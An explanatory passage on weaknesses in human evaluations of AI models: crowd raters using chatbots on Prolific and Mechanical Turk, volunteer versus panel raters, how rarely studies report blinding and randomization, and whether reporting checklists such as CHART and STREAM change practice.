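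The share of participants who use AI to answer can differ greatly between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025, with about 50 people on each. They required an approval rate above 98% on both. Based on copying, pasting and participants' own admissions, they suspected that 8% of the Prolific group and 84% of the Mechanical Turk group had used AI. The 8% is only four people, so the true rate on Prolific could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%, but that uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between the platforms. The survey included written answers, and people are more tempted to use a chatbot for those than for a choice between A and B.

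Suppose that people are evenly split between two models, but the chatbots they consult choose model X 80% of the time. If 1% of the votes come from chatbots, X's win rate is 50.3%. If 84% do, it is 75%, and the study mostly measures the chatbots' preferences. Since language models tend to favor answers like their own, this bias could also benefit whichever company's chatbot the raters use most.

AI use is harder to detect in votes than in written answers because a click contains no writing to examine. About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers, but Prolific's optional detector examines only open-ended text. Clients approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 where the instructions clearly forbade AI. A high approval rate is therefore poor evidence that a rater works without AI.

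Researchers can ask raters for written reasons and check these for signs of AI use. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded readers whose explanations a detector classified as AI-written. But a rater could still get the verdict from a chatbot and write the explanation unaided. Speed is also a weak signal of AI use. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers, including 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI use, and nearly two-thirds of the 44 had taken unusually fast work as a sign of it. But the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study took longer than the others, with a median of 607 seconds against 372, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

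Attempts to prevent AI use have had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, and none appeared to, but the drop from four people to none could be chance. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27% of participants of using AI, and 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. Choosing a better platform made much more difference than either measure. A few workers submit most of the AI-assisted responses on Prolific, so Sehgal and colleagues also recommend that platforms track warning signs for each worker across many studies.

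### Open voting sites and recruited panels

Visitors to an open site such as Chatbot Arena bring real questions, have no financial incentive to rush and cast far more votes than most researchers could afford to buy, but researchers don't know who they are. Arena's public data contain no ages or occupations, so Khalaf and colleagues could group voters only by the language of their prompts. Their sample from 2025 was also unrepresentative, with 4,842 votes from people writing in Polish and only 2,565 from people writing in Chinese.

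Analysts could reweight the votes by language, but not by age or profession within a language. If most of Arena's English-speaking visitors are young programmers, its ranking may be right only for them, and the published votes wouldn't show it. An optional question about age and occupation after the vote would help, although those who answered would also be self-selected.

A recruited panel lets researchers set quotas and correct for known differences, but its members are still self-selected, because every member chose to join the panel and then chose the task from a list. Members also have to think of something to ask, and a question invented for a task that pays £9 an hour may differ from one they need answered.

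Volunteers and panels sometimes agree. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a blind quiz in *The New York Times* in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI. In their own study, general readers chose prompted AI 57% of the time for writing quality. The passages were different, so the similarity may be a coincidence. The quiz's large sample can also make the estimate of volunteers' preferences very precise without showing that other readers share them.

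When an open site and a panel rank models differently, the cause may be the raters or the prompts. Researchers could separate the two by showing the panel a random sample of the site's prompts and answers. If the panel chose the same winners as the site's visitors, the difference in rankings would come from the prompts. If it didn't, either the two groups want different things from the answers or one group is missing errors that the other caught. Fact-checking the disputed answers could show which.

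## How often studies blind and randomize their raters

A published study can leave its readers in three different positions on blinding. The researchers may state that they hid the models' names, state that they didn't, or not mention the matter. Readers often take silence to mean no, or yes if they trust the journal, but either is a guess. The same is true of randomization. Here is an invented paragraph from a methods section:

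> Two chatbots answered 40 patient questions. Five physicians from our department independently scored all 80 answers for accuracy and helpfulness on a five-point scale. We blinded the assessment.

A reader can infer that five raters each scored both chatbots. "Blinded" probably means that the researchers removed the chatbots' names, but it could mean only that the physicians couldn't see one another's scores. Both meanings occur in *Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality*, in which an oral surgeon and a trainee rated 108 answers from three models. Its paragraph on blinding first mentions that the raters couldn't see each other's scores, and then that the researchers concealed the models. *Artificial Intelligence as a Support Tool for Preoperative Patient Education in Anesthesiology* is clearer because it explains that "full blinding conditions" meant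 the raters weren't told which model wrote each answer.

The invented paragraph contains no information about the order in which the physicians read the answers. Every physician may have read the first chatbot's answer before the second's, or the researchers may have shuffled the answers without reporting it, so a reader should record randomization as "not reported" rather than "not used". It is also unclear whether the five physicians helped design the study or could recognize the chatbots by their style.

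Papers could clear up most of this with two more sentences like those in the oral surgery study. Its researchers showed raters the answers in random order, told them not to try to identify the models, and acknowledged that a model's habit of using bullet points might have revealed its identity.

### Counting the studies

The older audits come from research on computer-generated text. *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 89 papers from two 2018 conferences. Judging by the survey's other percentages, about 50 of these papers included a human evaluation. Only 12.5% of those, or roughly six papers, reported design details such as item order, randomization or counterbalancing. Order could have affected the ratings in many of the rest, because every rater saw every example in 83% of the papers that gave the relevant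 numbers. Only 55% gave the number of raters.

*Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (2021), a survey of research on creative text, similarly found that almost none of the papers it covered discussed the order in which raters saw the outputs. It recommends either shuffling the outputs or always keeping the same order. Keeping the same order is a poor choice when comparing systems, because it gives all the raters the same error, as in Mathur and colleagues' translation data.

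For blinding, the most useful count is from medicine. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies. Raters were blinded in 41 and unblinded in 20, and 80 studies gave no explicit information. (These add up to 141, so one study is missing.)

For comparison, in an open clinical trial, at least some of the people involved know which patients received which treatment. The person who assesses the results can often still be blinded, for instance by having an outside committee judge photographs or recordings. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, checked how often assessors were blinded in open trials published in four leading medical journals in 2010. The last column of the table shows the lowest and highest possible share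 of blinded studies, depending on how many of the studies that didn't report whether they used blinding actually did.

| | Studies | Blinded | Not blinded | Not reported | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models in healthcare, 2024 review | 142 | 29% | 14% | 56% | 29–86% |
| Open clinical trials, 2010 | 125 | 26% | 22% | 51% | 26–78% |
| Trials described as double-blind, 2010 | 100 | 46% | 0% | 54% | 46–100% |

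A study described as "blind" may not have blinded its raters. In the last row, more than half of the trials reported as double-blind didn't state whether the assessors were blinded.

Of the 61 healthcare studies that addressed blinding, 67% used it. That figure is probably too high for the full set of reviewed studies, because researchers who blind their raters have more reason to mention it than those who don't. If 90% of the studies that used blinding reported it, the true share across all the reviewed studies is 32%. If only half reported it, the share is 58%. Nothing in the review shows which estimate is closer.

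Blinding may also have mattered less in some of the unblinded studies. Only 29 of the 142 compared one language model with another. If raters in the others saw answers from a single chatbot, they had no competing model to favor, although knowing that a machine wrote the answers could still have affected their scores.

### Who does the assessing

Kahan and colleagues found that the use of blinded assessment in open trials hardly depended on what the assessors had to judge. The share of trials that used it was between 24% and 32% for most kinds of outcome, including subjective ratings and instrument readings. It varied much more with who made the judgement. Assessment was blinded in 15 of the 21 trials with independent assessors (71%), in 6 of the 25 where a doctor or carer did it (24%), and in 1 of the 22 where patients assessed themselves (5%). Part of this gap may be due to better reporting,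 since reports of trials with independent assessors more often stated whether assessment was blinded.

A patient may have a scar or a side effect that reveals the treatment. A chatbot's name is much easier to hide, because anyone can paste its answers into a plain document. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* recommends "blinded evaluation where feasible" for future studies, and blinding is nearly always feasible for written answers. Tam and colleagues suggest that cost, logistics or lack of awareness might explain why some researchers didn't blind their raters, but the studies gave no reasons.

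Using raters from outside the team, such as doctors at another hospital, would probably help here too, because a colleague who watched the researchers collect the answers can't be blinded afterwards. In the clinical studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed, most raters came from a single institution.

### Newer audits and their gaps

All these figures are old by the standards of AI. Tam and colleagues' review appeared in September 2024, and a more recent count of blinding is hard to find. Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025) reviewed 137 studies of chatbots' health advice and found that only 39.4% gave the date when the researchers queried the chatbot. Without a date, readers may not know which version of a model the raters judged. Yang and Ko reviewed 71 studies in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (August 2026) and found that most panels had five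 raters or fewer. Yang and Ko recorded the raters' characteristics and the evaluation approach, but their list of extracted items has no separate entry for blinding.

Academic papers supply all of these counts, so they don't show how often AI companies blind the raters behind their own announcements.

A reported safeguard may also have failed in practice. In 2023, Belz, Thomson and colleagues tried to select human evaluations of language systems that other laboratories could repeat. Only 13% of the papers had both low enough barriers and enough obtainable information. All but one of the experiments they then selected had flaws that made it doubtful that they were worth repeating. Reiter, who worked on these failures with Thomson and Belz, writes in *Common flaws in NLP evaluation experiments* (2024) that peer reviewers generally miss such flaws, and he blames a research culture that puts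 too little weight on careful experiments. Their findings suggest that some of the studies in the "blinded" column would prove flawed if examined closely, though nobody has measured how many.

Readers who have only the published paper can consider whether a missing safeguard could account for its result. Visible model names usually shift the win rate between evenly matched models by only a few points, so unreported blinding matters a great deal for a 54% win rate and much less for 75%. Unreported placement is harder to discount, because position effects can be as large as Copilot Arena's, and most of a model's lead could come from always having the better position.

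### What researchers have to report

Several groups have written standards that would fill these gaps. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) is a general template for language research, with questions about the systems, the outputs, the evaluators and the experimental design. The newer standards are more specific about blinding.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for AI companies that publish tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Each criterion earns a full point, half a point or nothing. Three of them apply when people grade the model's answers:

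| | Required for half a point | Also required for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| Graders | Qualifications and any institutional affiliation | Number of graders, how the company recruited them, and any training |
| Grading process | Content of the instructions, and whether grading was blinded | Number of graders per answer, and how they settled disagreements |
| Agreement | Whether agreement was high | A suitable statistic, or a reason for not giving one |

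A company that doesn't mention blinding therefore gets no points for the grading process, however well it describes the rest. But a company can earn every point without saying how it ordered the answers. Random order appears only in an example paragraph, in which graders see shuffled answers without knowing whether a person or a model wrote each one.

STREAM also covers human baselines, the scores of people who take the same test as the model. Companies have to describe who these people were, how they were recruited, what they scored, how their test differed from the model's, and how the company elicited their performance. McCaslin and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues (2025), who recommend standards for such baselines. One problem they mention is that a company can advertise a model as "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were.

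*Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) includes a checklist of 12 items and 39 subitems. Under this checklist, researchers should report the number and characteristics of the evaluators and whether they were blinded to the chatbot's identity. No subitem covers the order of the answers. The shorter checklist for abstracts also leaves out blinding.

Van der Lee and colleagues tell researchers to randomize or counterbalance the presentation order and to report it, but their list of best practices omits blinding. CHART has the opposite gap, so a medical team could follow it fully and still show the same chatbot first every time. Researchers in each field seem to have written down the precaution they already worried about.

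*The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, used to judge the risk of bias in medical question-and-answer studies, also covers whether blinding worked. Under its criteria, researchers should describe how they checked, for example by asking evaluators whether they could identify the AI's answer. By that standard, OpenAI's admission that GDPval's blinding was imperfect is useful but incomplete, because OpenAI doesn't report how many experts recognized the AI.

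### Do checklists change conduct?

The usual objection to reporting standards is that they change what researchers write but not what they do. McCaslin and colleagues accept this limit, saying that a company can comply fully with STREAM even if its evaluation is badly flawed, as long as readers can see the flaws. For example, a company can meet the blinding requirement by reporting that grading was not blinded.

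The timing of the CHART checklist makes the problem worse. The CHART Collaborative advises researchers to use it early in writing up a study, when they have usually finished collecting the ratings. By then it is too late to shuffle the answers, and it may be too late to find out whether anyone did. *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information*, a July 2026 comparison of four chatbots, followed CHART only "where the available study records permitted". *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots* also used CHART, and notes that completing the checklist didn't validate the study's evaluation method.

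*Patient Engagement with Conversational Agents in Health Applications 2016–2022*, a review of 14 randomized trials, provides some evidence for the objection. Nine of the trials declared compliance with CONSORT, the main reporting standard for clinical trials, or supplied its checklist. Only three of the 14 blinded the people who assessed the data, so at least six of the nine did not. This doesn't contradict their declarations, because a trial can comply with CONSORT and still report that nobody was blinded. The figures on harms are stronger evidence. When the reviewers checked the trials against CONSORT, they found that 12 of the 14 had failed to report harms or unintended effects. These 12 must include at least seven of the nine, so the checklist didn't guarantee complete reporting. Fourteen trials are too few to support a general conclusion, and some of the nine might have reported even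 less without the checklist.

The CHART Collaborative, however, cites research showing that reporting improves after a guideline appears. It only hopes that attention to the checklist will also "indirectly improve" the rigor with which studies are conducted. This hope is reasonable for blinding in particular, because removing names from a document takes minutes, and researchers who expect to have to report that their raters knew which chatbot wrote each answer may choose to remove them. No study of chatbot evaluations has tested this argument directly.

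Repeating Tam and colleagues' review on newer studies could make better reporting look like more blinding. If the share of studies that report blinding rose from 29% to 60%, researchers might be blinding their raters more often, or those who always did might have started to mention it. Up to 86% of the earlier studies could have been blinded, so only a figure above that would rule out the second explanation. A better test would be to assign the checklist at random to some research teams before they recruit their raters, then inspect the files that raters in both groups saw.

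Software can more directly change how researchers run studies. Thomson and Belz (2024), in *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems*, argue that many mistakes come from running experiments by hand and that researchers should automate as much of the process as is practical. *Performance of large language models in delivering accurate and comprehensible patient information* automated blinding and ordering with a web page that hid the models' names and shuffled the answers separately for each question and each rater. The code is online. A bug in such a program would affect every rater, so researchers need to test the program before the study starts. But the program can also record what each rater saw and in which order, which lets other researchers check the methods section against the data.
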